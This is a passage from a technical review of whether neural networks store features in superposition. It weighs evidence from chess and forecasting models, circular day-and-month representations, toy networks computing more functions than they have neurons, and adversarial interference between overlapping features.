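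Even with a known list, a score can mislead. In the chess model's first layer, probes found little information about the board, yet a dictionary scored 0.52 on board reconstruction. Shi and colleagues explain that many pieces were still on their starting squares, which made them easy to guess. When Karvonen and colleagues left out those squares, the score fell to 0.01.

Othello has two colours of disc and 64 squares, which gives 128 properties, fewer than the layer's width of 512. Chess has twelve kinds of piece, which gives 768 properties, more than the same width of 512. Linear probes read the chess properties with an average F1 of 0.98. The chess model therefore appears to pass the count test, and the list of properties didn't come from its activations.

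The trouble is that the 768 properties can't vary separately. White has only one king, so "white king on e1" rules out the other 63 squares. Eight features for the king's column and eight for its row can replace 64 features for its square. A probe for e1 then adds "column e" and "row 1" and checks whether the total exceeds 1.5. The rules of chess allow similar savings for other pieces:

| Pieces, both colours | Properties | Orthogonal features needed | Reason |
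|---|---|---|---|
| Kings | 128 | 32 | One per side, so a column and a row are enough |
| Queens | 128 | 32 | The same, except when a pawn has become a second queen |
| Bishops | 128 | 64 | A side's two bishops stay on squares of opposite colours, so each can have its own column and row |
| Pawns | 128 | 96 | They never stand on the first or last row |
| Knights | 128 | 128 | One feature per square |
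| Rooks | 128 | 128 | One feature per square |
| Total | 768 | 480 | |

A layer of 512 dimensions can hold all 480 of these features without any overlap, and linear probes would still read nearly every property correctly. Nothing suggests that the chess model uses exactly this code, but because it could, the 768 readable properties don't establish superposition. Researchers could test for this code by estimating the 64 directions for the white king, which should span about 15 dimensions if the model stores a column and a row but could span many more if it has a separate feature for each square.

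Compared on the six tests, the two bodies of evidence have different gaps:

| Test | Dictionaries on language models | Chess model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent feature list | fail: the latents come from the activations, and someone chooses how many | partly: the list comes from the game, but its items constrain one another |
| Overlap | not shown: latents can overlap when features don't | not measured |
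| Joint recovery | partly: one autoencoder reads all the latents, but may miss the true features | mostly: linear probes average 0.98 on real games |
| Count above width | pass only if latents are features | not shown: 480 orthogonal features could carry the 768 properties |
| Predicted dependence on sparsity and width | partly: activations are sparse, but nobody measured how errors grow | not tested |
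| Use by the network | pass for the latents that researchers steered or edited | not tested in this study |

### A forecasting model that gained little from a wider dictionary

If a wide dictionary helps because features outnumber neurons, it should help less in a network with few features to store. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) tested this on PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts quantities such as electricity use, road traffic and the weather. A single-layer version performed about as well as the published deeper ones. Yıldırım trained dictionaries on its MLP neurons with 0.5, 1 and 4 times as many latents as neurons, then ran the model on the reconstructed activations.

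On average, the effects of the largest and smallest dictionaries on forecasting error differed by only 0.214%. The difference was larger for one of the traffic forecasts, where the smallest dictionary raised the error by 3.0% and the largest by 1.2%. In that case, about two thirds of the largest dictionary's latents never fired, leaving roughly 1.4 live latents per neuron.

On most datasets, more than 93% of the largest dictionary's latents fired, and it always reconstructed the activations more accurately than the smallest dictionary. The extra accuracy barely affected the forecasts, and multiplying the ten most active latents by five moved them by only about 0.03 standard deviations. By the standards often applied to language models, the firing and reconstruction results alone might suggest that the layer holds many extra features. Yıldırım concludes that good forecasts on these benchmarks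 don't require superposition, but doesn't claim that it is absent.

That caution is justified. If a dictionary with half as many latents as neurons preserves the model's predictions, the information behind them must lie in a space with at most half the layer's dimensions, but that space could still hold many features. Suppose a layer has ten neurons and all its useful activity lies in a plane, with eleven rare on-off features spaced around a circle. Four latents, one for each direction along two axes of the plane, can rebuild every point in it. A dictionary with five latents, half the number of neurons, would therefore preserve the predictions as well as one with forty, even though the layer has more features than neurons.

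In this example, a wider dictionary could still rebuild most inputs with one active latent instead of two. Comparing the number of active latents each dictionary needs per input would therefore be more sensitive to superposition than comparing forecasts. But a lower number would not be conclusive evidence of superposition, because going from eight latents to sixteen gives the same reduction in Thorpe's semi-local code, where no features overlap.

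## Days of the week arranged on a circle

A sparse autoencoder gives each latent a single direction, but some properties may need several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in calendar order around a circle. If each day is a feature, the circle packs seven features into two dimensions. But if the feature is a position in the week, two coordinates can represent it without overlap, as in an ordinary distributed code.

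### Finding the circles

A wide dictionary tends to cover a circle with many latents that each capture only part of the shape, as Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* also describes. Engels and colleagues therefore sorted about 25,000 latents from a middle layer of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters by similarity of direction. They rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. They inspected roughly 500 of the clusters by eye and found circles for days, months and the years of the 20th century. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found only days and months. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses most of them.

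A feature with two dimensions could simply be two smaller features side by side. The group calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it in either of these ways:

- into statistically independent parts, as with latitude and longitude
- into cases that never occur together, some of which need fewer dimensions, as with separate features for breeds of dog

A circle does not allow the first kind of split because each coordinate constrains the other. On a circle of radius 1, if one coordinate is 0.6, the other must be 0.8 or −0.8. But seven exact points would fail the second condition if it were applied strictly, because a line through any two of them is one-dimensional and contains two sevenths of the cases. Engels and colleagues therefore treat irreducibility as a matter of degree. For the days, a narrow band could hold 47.5% of the points, and the two coordinates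 shared at least 0.95 bits of information under every rotation. On a score combining the two measures, the days ranked 9th of the 1,000 clusters, the years 15th and the months 28th.

### Adding days to Monday

To test whether models use the circles, the group gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of starting day and number of days from one to seven. They did the same for months.

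| Model | Correct on days (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clear circles but does about as well as guessing, so a circle alone doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

In the two larger models, the group edited the activations at the token naming the day. They fitted a linear map from the top five principal components to positions on a circle, then moved the point from one day's position to another's. They replaced everything else in the activation vector with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. In layer 8 of Mistral, the edit left the original answer's logit an average of 2.58 below the new answer's. The gap was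 2.01 when the group used the plane they had found with the sparse autoencoder.

Shi and colleagues point out that this shows the plane is enough to set the answer when the rest of the vector is averaged out, not that the model computes with a circle. The edit also fits both interpretations of the days. If the days are seven features with evenly spaced directions, moving the point from Monday to Thursday switches one feature off and another on, which changes the activations in the same way as moving a single position around the week.

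The group also placed the point inside and outside the circle and found that the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. Seven separate features would also produce this result. If their directions have equal length, the angle alone determines which one has the largest dot product with the point.

### Seven features, two coordinates or 168 hours

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and each input contains exactly one day. The directions of neighbouring days have a dot product of about 0.62. A ReLU with a bias of about −0.62 outputs zero for every day except the one present, and rescaling its output for that day gives exactly 1. A linear decoder does much worse, with an R² of 1/3 for each day. If the days are counted as features, there are seven features in two dimensions, so the packing degree is 3.5.

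If the features are instead the circle's two coordinates, their directions are orthogonal, a linear decoder reads both perfectly, and the packing degree is 0. If the features are the hours of the week, the same plane holds 168 of them, or 84 per dimension, provided the activations are precise enough. As with Thorpe's four-neuron code, the number of features depends on what one calls a feature.

In an example from *Spectral Superposition* (2026), a model represents rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails as opposite points on a third axis. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks used the same arrangement for five independent features in three dimensions, but the five items in this example are values of only two variables, the choice of hand and the side of the coin. The paper calls overlap between related items structural interference, to distinguish it from incidental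 interference between unrelated ones.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) combines the two ways of counting. It proposes that mutually exclusive features form groups, that features within a group are in superposition, and that different groups occupy orthogonal subspaces. On this view, the days are in superposition, but they can share a plane only because they are mutually exclusive.

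None of this explains why the days are in calendar order, which the post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* describes as the interesting part of the finding. In a pentagon of independent, equally common features, swapping any two leaves the loss unchanged. Seven days can go around a circle in 360 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections, and twelve months in almost 20 million. A shortage of dimensions doesn't favour calendar order over the others, so something else must relate neighbouring days.

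### When overlap helps

The days of the week may be arranged on a circle because neighbouring days occur together, which allows the helpful overlap, or constructive interference, that Prieto and colleagues found between correlated features.

Suppose a network has one dimension for the words "December" and "Christmas", each either present (1) or absent (0). It could give them the same direction or opposite ones:

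| Words in the passage | Same direction, length 1/√2 | Opposite directions, length 1, with a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Both | reads 1 and 1 (correct) | reads 0 and 0 (total squared error 2) |
| Only one | reads 0.5 and 0.5 (total squared error 0.5) | reads 1 and 0 (correct) |

When two words share a direction and both are present, each supplies half of the other's reading. Sharing a direction gives a lower average error if the words occur together in more than a fifth of the passages that contain either. Both readings are accurate if the words nearly always occur together, but if they often occur apart, the shared code can't be used to determine which word is present.

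The same thing can happen around a circle. Suppose a position θ in the year determines twelve month features. Month k is at position θₖ, and its feature's value, relative to its average, is cos(θ − θₖ). Give the months evenly spaced directions with a squared length of 1/6. When θ is at January, January's value is 1, and a linear decoder gets exactly 1, with 1/6 coming from January's own signal and 5/6 from the other eleven months. This works because the sine and cosine of θ determine all twelve features.

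Real months are less regular, but in Wikipedia January appears more often with December and February than with August. In Prieto and colleagues' word network, which had a width of 1,000, the month directions formed a circle when projected onto their two main components. "Christmas" lay near the months it tends to occur with. When "Christmas" was the only input word, its reading was only about 0.2, but related words improved the reading in 81% of the test passages that contained it. A negative bias and the ReLU helped suppress false readings when those related words appeared without "Christmas".

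A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, and no two of their directions were orthogonal. This is superposition only in the weak sense, because twelve directions can overlap in 1,000 dimensions and still be linearly independent. The circle is only a projection of the directions onto two of those dimensions.

The vocabulary as a whole gives better evidence for the strong sense. In a network of width 800, 4,595 words passed a recovery threshold of 0.5, or 5.7 words per dimension. Of these, 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. But the threshold is low, and the words are correlated.

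A network can arrange words meaningfully without recovering each one accurately. Words with an R² below 0.3 still formed clusters by topic.

### Circles without correlated features

A network can also learn a circle because it needs one for a calculation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, where 112 + 1 gives 0. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no numbers tended to occur together, yet the network arranged them in circles because it needed their sines and cosines to do the addition.

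They call such quantities value-coding features, in contrast to presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is there. In another experiment, they trained a network to say in which of eight compass directions one American city lies from another. The network learned the cities' coordinates, and a linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the directions for these coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions. The network's calculation therefore depends mainly on two features, the coordinates, although a researcher who counted each city as a feature would find 1,000.

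Language models could have both kinds of circle. Correlations in text might put the days in order, and the model might then use that order for arithmetic.

### Measurements that could separate the explanations

| Measurement | If each day is a feature | If the feature is a position in the week |
|---|---|---|
| A point halfway between two days | both days are partly present | a time between them |
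| Two distant days at the same token | a decoder can recover both | one position can't represent both |
| A wider layer or less weight decay | the circle should fade as the days get their own dimensions | the circle should remain if the network calculates with it |

Engels and colleagues found that Mistral represents some phrases at points between neighbouring days or months. "Very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday than plain "Monday" did, and "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday. "Weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. These results are some evidence for a continuous position on the circle, but adding the directions for two neighbouring days also gives a point between them. "Weekend", for example, could activate the directions for both Saturday and Sunday. A stronger test would place the activations halfway between Monday and Tuesday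 and check whether the model behaves as if the time were midnight or as if the prompt had mentioned both days.

Distant days would be more informative. If a shop opens on Monday and Thursday, adding their directions gives a vector of length 0.45 that points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Tuesday and Wednesday, each at about a quarter of full strength, give the same vector. So even a nonlinear decoder can't recover graded values for all seven days from the plane. Researchers could use sentences that require a model to track random sets of days at one token, then test whether one decoder recovers them all and how many dimensions it needs. If it needs about seven, the days are separate features that mostly have their own dimensions, and the circle is only part of their arrangement.

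Prieto and colleagues varied the width and weight decay of their word networks. As the layer widened, the months became nearly orthogonal while the rarer Roman numerals kept an ordered arrangement. Topic clusters were distinct at width 200, weaker at 800, and distinct again when training included weight decay. The same comparison for days in language models would require models that differ only in these settings, and GPT-2, Mistral and Llama differ in too many other ways.

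Correlations are hard to remove from the training text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved that the word embeddings of the months form a circle if how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. Each row of the co-occurrence table is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the table's main patterns are sine and cosine waves around the year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths from how musical chords occur together.

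But when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, the circular arrangement of the months survived in embeddings of moderate width. They attribute this to a hidden variable that affects many words at once. For example, if that variable is the season, "December" and "January" both tend to occur near "snow" even if they never appear together. To rule out correlation as the cause of a circle, an experiment would therefore have to remove these indirect links too.

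### Curves that share dimensions

Even if the days are one feature, that feature could be in superposition with others. Engels and colleagues propose that a layer's activations are a sum of many sparse features, each in its own small subspace, and that these subspaces are nearly orthogonal. On this account, the features are in superposition if the dimensions of their subspaces add up to more than the layer's width.

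For example, three dimensions can hold two circles. Let the angle a represent the day and b the month, and let the activations be

h = (cos a, sin a + cos b, sin b).

Each circle lies in a plane and needs two coordinates, but the two planes share the middle axis, so together the circles occupy three dimensions instead of four. If a is 60 degrees and b is 37 degrees, h is about (0.5, 1.67, 0.6). Two values of a give the first number, and two values of b give the third. The four combinations would make the middle number 1.67, 0.07, −0.07 or −1.67, so only one fits. A nonlinear decoder can therefore recover both angles, except when the two contributions to the middle number cancel exactly.

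Modell looked for such curves in Llama 2-7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Modell's method finds functions of the release year that a linear decoder can read, then estimates the directions that encode them. The years lay along a curve that bent through several dimensions, and the five leading functions roughly separated the decades. Moving the activations along the curve changed the release year the model gave. Similar functions for places in the United States distinguished many individual states.

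A curve like this uses several dimensions for one variable, which leaves fewer for other variables. A layer of 4,096 dimensions could hold at most 819 five-dimensional curves without overlap. But Modell assumes that the contributions of different concepts add together, and doesn't measure how much their subspaces overlap. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also adds two curves together in Llama-3.2, one for the mean of a probability distribution and one for its standard deviation. It places them in independent subspaces, so they don't have to share dimensions.

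| Test | Days in Mistral | Words in Wikipedia passages | Years in Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent feature list | partly: the calendar supplies the list, but the prompts start from one day at a time | partly: the vocabulary supplies the list, but the words are correlated | partly: release dates supply one variable |
| Overlap | pass only if each day is a feature | pass | not measured between concepts |
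| Joint recovery | not tested with several days | pass at a low threshold | not tested with many concepts |
| Count above width | pass within the plane only if each day is a feature | pass at a low threshold | not tested |
| Predicted dependence on sparsity and width | not tested | partly: the arrangement changes with width, word frequency and weight decay | not tested |
| Use by the network | pass for the edited plane | pass, but easily: the network only copies its input | pass for the edited curve |

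To show that curved features are in superposition, researchers would have to recover many of them from the same activations and add up the dimensions of their subspaces. If the total exceeded the layer's width, some of the subspaces would have to overlap, whether the week counts as one feature or seven.

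## Small networks said to compute more functions than they have neurons

A network has to compute new features from the ones it has stored, which is harder to do in a narrow layer than storing them. Each neuron applies its activation function to one weighted sum, so 50 ReLU neurons can apply a ReLU to only 50 inputs separately. Computation in superposition means evaluating more functions than there are neurons by sharing neurons among inputs that are rarely active together.

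Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for some families of tasks, computing needs far more width than storing. In one family, the network has to output the ANDs of d′ pairs of on-off inputs in any specified order. (The AND of two inputs is 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise.) The weights have to encode the order, which takes about d′ log d′ bits because there are d′! possible orders. A network of width m with a fixed number of layers has on the order of m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, d′ can be at most of order m²/log m. For a width of 1,000, that is about 100,000 ANDs, up to a constant factor, whereas the number of sparse features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Shi and colleagues point out that the limit applies to a design that must be able to handle every order, and a single function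 may need much less width.

### Absolute values on forty neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this takes two neurons per input if inputs don't share neurons, and a network with three inputs and six neurons learned exactly that solution. They then trained a network with 100 inputs and 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 inputs separately. When the inputs were dense, each neuron represented one input. When they were sparse enough, neurons responded to several inputs, and the network represented more inputs than it had neurons.

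In one arrangement they traced, a neuron reads one input strongly and another weakly. For example, it might compute h = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), then add ½h to the first output and 2h to the second:

- If only x₁ is active, with a value of 1, then h = 2. The first output is 1, which is correct, but the second is 4 instead of 0.
- If only x₂ is active, with a value of −1, then h = ½. The second output is 1, which is correct, and the first is 0.25 instead of 0.

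Another neuron fixes the large error by firing on x₁ and subtracting more than 4 from the second output. A ReLU on that output then turns the negative total into zero, so the second output is badly wrong only when both inputs are active.

This is a real example of shared computation, but it's hard to say how much the network gained. Elhage and colleagues note that they couldn't compare losses across sparsity levels, because making the inputs sparser changes the task. The network also had a ReLU on each of its 100 outputs, so its 40 hidden neurons weren't its only source of nonlinearity.

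### The AND of every pair

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which takes 4,950 neurons for 100 inputs. Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and gives it a bias of −1, so the neuron fires when at least two of those inputs are active. To read the AND of a and b, one averages the neurons connected to both.

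Suppose there are 1,000 neurons, each connected to about 10 of the 100 inputs. About 10 neurons are then connected to both a and b. If only a and b are active, these neurons all output 1, so their average is 1. If a and c are active instead, only those of the 10 that are also connected to c fire, so the average is about 0.1 instead of 0. Sparsity keeps such errors small.

The proof covers every input with a fixed maximum number of active features, but only for very large networks. It requires a width of order (log d)⁸/ε² for d features and an error of at most ε. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ d)⁸ is 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1 and the unknown constant set to one, the construction would need 2.5 trillion neurons, about five times as many as a network with one neuron per pair of features.

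### Fifty neurons and a hundred inputs

Training wouldn't necessarily find anything like a designed network. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, seemed to have a trained example. To test a method that splits a network's weights into parts, they trained 50 ReLU neurons to produce xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. A skip connection carried the inputs past the neurons to the output, so the neurons apparently only had to supply the ReLU(xᵢ) terms.

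Their baseline gave 50 inputs one neuron each and ignored the other 50. The trained network spread its neurons over all 100 inputs and had a lower loss. They described it as computing more functions than it had neurons. But they suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. Braun and colleagues had given each input a fixed random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and the output layer read each input back by taking a dot product with its direction. Random directions in that space typically have dot products of about 0.03, so the skip connection also leaked a little of every input into every other output. To reach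 the target, the neurons therefore had to produce

ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M cancels the leak.

This extra term makes the task easier for a network with too few neurons. Suppose a network has two inputs and one neuron, and one input is active at a time, with a value of 1 or −1 equally often. With the clean target, ReLU(x), the average squared error is 1/4 if the neuron handles only the first input. The error is also 1/4 if the inputs share the neuron, which then computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and sends half of it to each output.

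If we add x₂/3 to the first target and x₁/3 to the second, the targets are 1 and 1/3 when x₁ is 1. A shared neuron that sends 2/3 to both outputs has an average squared error of 1/6, below the baseline of 1/4, but its two outputs are always equal, so they don't show which input was active. Mixing helps only up to a point, and the advantage is gone at a strength of 2/3.

Bhagat and colleagues found the same pattern in the larger network. They trained it with random mixing matrices whose entries differed in magnitude, and the loss fell until the typical entry was about 0.03, then rose. The shared neuron in the small example responds to the direction (1, 1), which the mixing matrix M multiplies by a positive number, but not to (1, −1), which M multiplies by a negative number. In the trained networks, the neurons' directions also lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where M's multipliers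 are positive.

When they removed M, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. To check whether mixing merely helped training find a good solution, they trained a network with M, then continued training it on the clean target, and its loss went straight back to the baseline. The curves come from single runs without error bars, and a hand-built network based on M reproduced the pattern but didn't match the trained network's loss. So the exact mechanism remains unclear, but the evidence that the advantage depends on mixing is strong.

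### Why squared error can't reward sharing here

The limit on linear decoders explains why the advantage had to disappear. The network's output layer is a linear decoder of its 50 neurons, and the 100 clean targets are independent. Their R² scores therefore add up to at most 50, whatever the neurons compute. A network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and outputs the average for the rest reaches 50, so no other network of this design can have a lower squared error. Adding Mx makes the targets correlated, so the limit no longer applies.

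The original baseline outputs zero for the inputs it ignores. If each input is active with probability p, outputting the average target value instead lowers the squared error by a fraction 3p/8, which is 0.75% when p is 0.02 and 7.5% when p is 0.2. Bhagat and colleagues found that networks trained on dense inputs beat the baseline, even with the clean target. A hand-built network that handled half the inputs and added a constant to the other outputs did about as well as the trained networks or better.

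So a loss lower than one neuron per input would achieve isn't evidence of superposition. A network can reach it by fitting an easier part of the target or by adding a constant. A fair baseline must include the best solution without superposition for the same target and loss.

### A fourth-power loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the skip connection, which made the target exactly ReLU(x). Each of the 100 inputs was active with probability 0.02. When trained on squared error, the 50 neurons again computed ReLU for half the inputs and ignored the rest, but they computed it about equally well for all 100 when trained on the fourth power of the error.

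The one-neuron example shows why. With the clean target, the shared neuron makes two errors of 1/2 whenever an input is 1. Without sharing, the network makes no error on one input and an error of 1 on the other. The squared errors add up to 1/2 on average in both cases, but the fourth powers add up to 1/8 with sharing and 1/2 without, and sharing gives the lower average error for any exponent above 2.

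The experimental results are consistent with this. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the errors on different inputs by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the errors are zero and the others are equal. It was 0.999 with squared error, and between 0.028 and 0.046 with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8.

Evenly spread errors aren't enough to show superposition, though, because the shared neuron in the example also has equal errors, and its output doesn't show which input was active. The weights are better evidence. Each input strongly activates 5 to 7 neurons (5.5 on average), and each neuron responds strongly to 10 to 12 inputs (10.9 on average). The large weights are about 0.34 and the rest about −0.02, so when a single positive input is active, the ReLU outputs zero for every neuron that input doesn't strongly activate. The output layer then identifies the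 input from the active neurons.

To test this, they took the activations that one input produced and moved them onto another input's set of neurons, for every pair of inputs whose sets had the same size. The largest output was always the one for the second input. This shows that the choice of neurons determines which function the network outputs, although the test used one input at a time and checked only which output was largest.

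The losses on ordinary inputs, where two features are active on average, also favour a shared code:

| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1 |
| Designed code with small overlaps, described by three numbers | 1.12 |
| The trained network's own code, described by three numbers | 1.13 |
| Half the inputs, plus a constant for the rest | 26 |
| Half the inputs | 28 |
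| Random network | 56 |

The three numbers are one value for all the large weights, one for all the small weights, and a scale for the output layer. These numbers and the list of which neurons each input uses account for most of the network's performance.

The trained network can also be compared with one whose 50 neurons each handle two inputs that the network can't tell apart. By the calculation above, that network's loss would be about a quarter of the half-served network's, or roughly 7 times the trained network's. So the trained network did much better than it could have by confusing inputs in pairs. The loss uses fourth powers of the errors, which exaggerates these gaps. A 28-fold difference in loss corresponds to errors about 2.3 times as large.

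The shared code has almost no advantage in squared error. The limit on linear decoders still applies, so the code's total squared error can be at most 0.75% below the half-served network's, and its R² can't average much more than 0.5. The shared code has much lower error in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's plot of squared errors, which counts the error on each input only when that input is positive. The plot therefore leaves out the many small false readings on inactive inputs, which contribute almost nothing to the fourth-power error. To limit these false readings, the network scales down its outputs, so an input of 1 gives about 0.81.

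Whether the 100 functions count as recovered therefore depends on how accuracy is measured, as it did for Garg and colleagues' linear map. Setting small outputs to zero would remove many of the false readings and could raise the R² a good deal, but the paper doesn't test a decoder that does this.

A separate group, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), found the same contrast between losses in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. They trained small networks with 50 to 400 neurons and twice as many features, then calculated how many features could be active at once before a weighted sum and a threshold failed to detect some feature in the worst case. For networks trained on squared error, detection failed as soon as two features were active. With the fourth-power loss, the limit rose from about 4.5 active features at width 50 to 10.5 at width 400. Codes with random, untrained directions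 had limits of about 3.2 and 8.9 at those widths, so training helped, but random directions alone provide much of these codes' readability.

Other trained networks give partial support. *Neural networks learn bloom filters* (Gibson, 2026) describes a small network that learned a similar binary code for reporting which inputs were active, though its mechanism isn't fully explained. In *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* (2026), a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names only partly used the hand-designed mechanism.

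| Test | Absolute-value network | Braun and colleagues' network | Shared code with fourth-power loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent feature list | pass | pass | pass |
| Overlap | pass: sparse inputs share neurons | pass, but the mixing term rewards it | pass: 100 inputs share 50 neurons |
| Joint recovery | not measured for each input | not shown: the advantage vanishes with the clean target | pass for small absolute errors, but R² averages about 0.5 at most |
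| Count above width | likely, but without a stated accuracy | not shown | pass for small absolute errors |
| Predicted dependence on sparsity and width | partly: sharing begins as inputs become sparse | fail: the advantage follows the size of the mixing term | partly: wider layers tolerate more active features |
| Use by the network | pass: the outputs depend on the shared neurons | pass, for the mixed target | pass: moving the activations changes the output |

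The shared code is the clearest of the three cases, but it depends on an unusual loss. Language models train on the probability they assign to the next token, so the result shows that training can produce computation in superposition, but not that it does so in language models.

### Functions that random layers make readable

In larger networks, researchers often use probes to look for computed features. But a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every AND of two features, such as "red and square", readable by a probe. Reading such a function from a layer therefore doesn't show that training built it.

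A simplified version of Hänni and colleagues' proof uses ReLU neurons with random weights of +1 and −1. Any two inputs then divide the neurons into four groups of about equal size, according to the signs of their weights:

| Weights on the two inputs | Only the first is active | Only the second is active | Both are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| +1 and −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 and +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
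| −1 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the second and third rows from the first and halving the result gives 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND of the two inputs. Adding the second and third rows gives 1, 1 and 0, so the same neurons also indicate whether exactly one input is active. Other active inputs add noise, but averaging over many neurons reduces it.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to output the ANDs of all pairs of 100 inputs, usually with 1,000 neurons and three active inputs. Most of each neuron's input weights settled near two values, one positive and one negative, and the output layer combined the four groups in nearly the way just described. Every neuron contributed to every pair, unlike in Hänni and colleagues' sparse design. A similar pattern appeared when Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the output layer. Training the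 first layer as well improved the loss only by a constant factor.

Readable ANDs can also inflate a count of features. The width that a random layer needs grows far more slowly than the number of pairs of inputs, so with enough inputs the readable ANDs outnumber the neurons. But the ANDs can't all vary independently, because if "a and b" and "b and c" are both true, "a and c" must be too. Counting them as independent features would make an untrained layer appear to pass the count test.

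A probe for an AND therefore needs a random layer of the same width as a control. If the probe does clearly better on the trained layer, training has probably made the AND easier to read, but only an intervention could show that later layers use it.

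## Interference in adversarial attacks and in weights

If a layer uses superposition, a disturbance to one feature should leak into others in proportion to how much their directions overlap, even if the features are unrelated. Researchers have looked for such leaks in adversarial attacks and in the connections between layers. The leaks could also explain some side effects of fine-tuning. Related features can cause similar leaks in an ordinary distributed code, so each case needs a control that separates the two explanations.

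### How a small change adds up

An adversarial example is an input with a change so small that a person would still classify it correctly, but a network does not. On ordinary inputs, interference stays small because few features are active and their contributions partly cancel. An attacker can change every feature a little, choosing the sign of each change so that all the contributions add up.

Suppose the changes, taken together as a vector, have length η. The best attack on the reading of feature j makes each change proportional to the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ, which raises the reading by

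η √(Σᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²), where the sum includes feature j itself.

With orthogonal directions of length one, this is η. When features outnumber dimensions, the sum averages at least d/m, so the reading can typically rise by about η√(d/m).

In the earlier example of a million random directions in 2,000 dimensions, √(d/m) is about 22. An attack of length 0.05 changes a typical feature by only 0.00005, but it raises the target's reading by about 1.1, enough to make an absent feature look fully present. Interference on ordinary inputs with ten active features was only about 0.07, so a negative bias set to remove interference of that size can't stop the attack.

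Elhage and colleagues measured this effect in their toy autoencoders, with attacks limited to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are convincing explanations that don't involve it.

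Adversarial attacks can also work without superposition, because small changes add up across pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies them by weights of equal size, some positive and some negative, whose squares add up to 1. Changing every number by 2/255 with random signs typically shifts the score by about 0.008, but matching each change's sign to that of its weight shifts it by 0.43. This classifier has only one feature, so no features overlap. Evidence for superposition therefore has to come from which unrelated features an attack uses, or from how vulnerability changes with the number of features per dimension.

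### A classifier with known classes

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, examined both in a small linear network. Its input has one or more numbers for each class, and the correct label is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. The network compresses the input to m dimensions, then scores each of k classes by taking the dot product of the compressed input with that class's direction.

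To make class b overtake class a, an attacker has to move the activations along w_b − w_a. In the trained networks, the inputs for each class c added activation roughly along w_c, so the best attack changes those inputs in proportion to w_c·(w_b − w_a). This changes only the inputs for a and b if the class directions are orthogonal, but also changes inputs for unrelated classes if they overlap.

The group compared this prediction with attacks found by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an input to increase the network's loss while keeping the total change within a limit. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions had a similarity of about zero. But this agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because the weights determine the best attack on any linear network, and gradient descent should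 find that attack whether or not the classes overlap.

Changing the width is more informative. With as many dimensions as classes, the network gave the classes orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. Crowding mattered more than the number of classes. The network classified 87% of attacked inputs correctly with ten classes in five dimensions, but only 11% with eight classes in two dimensions.

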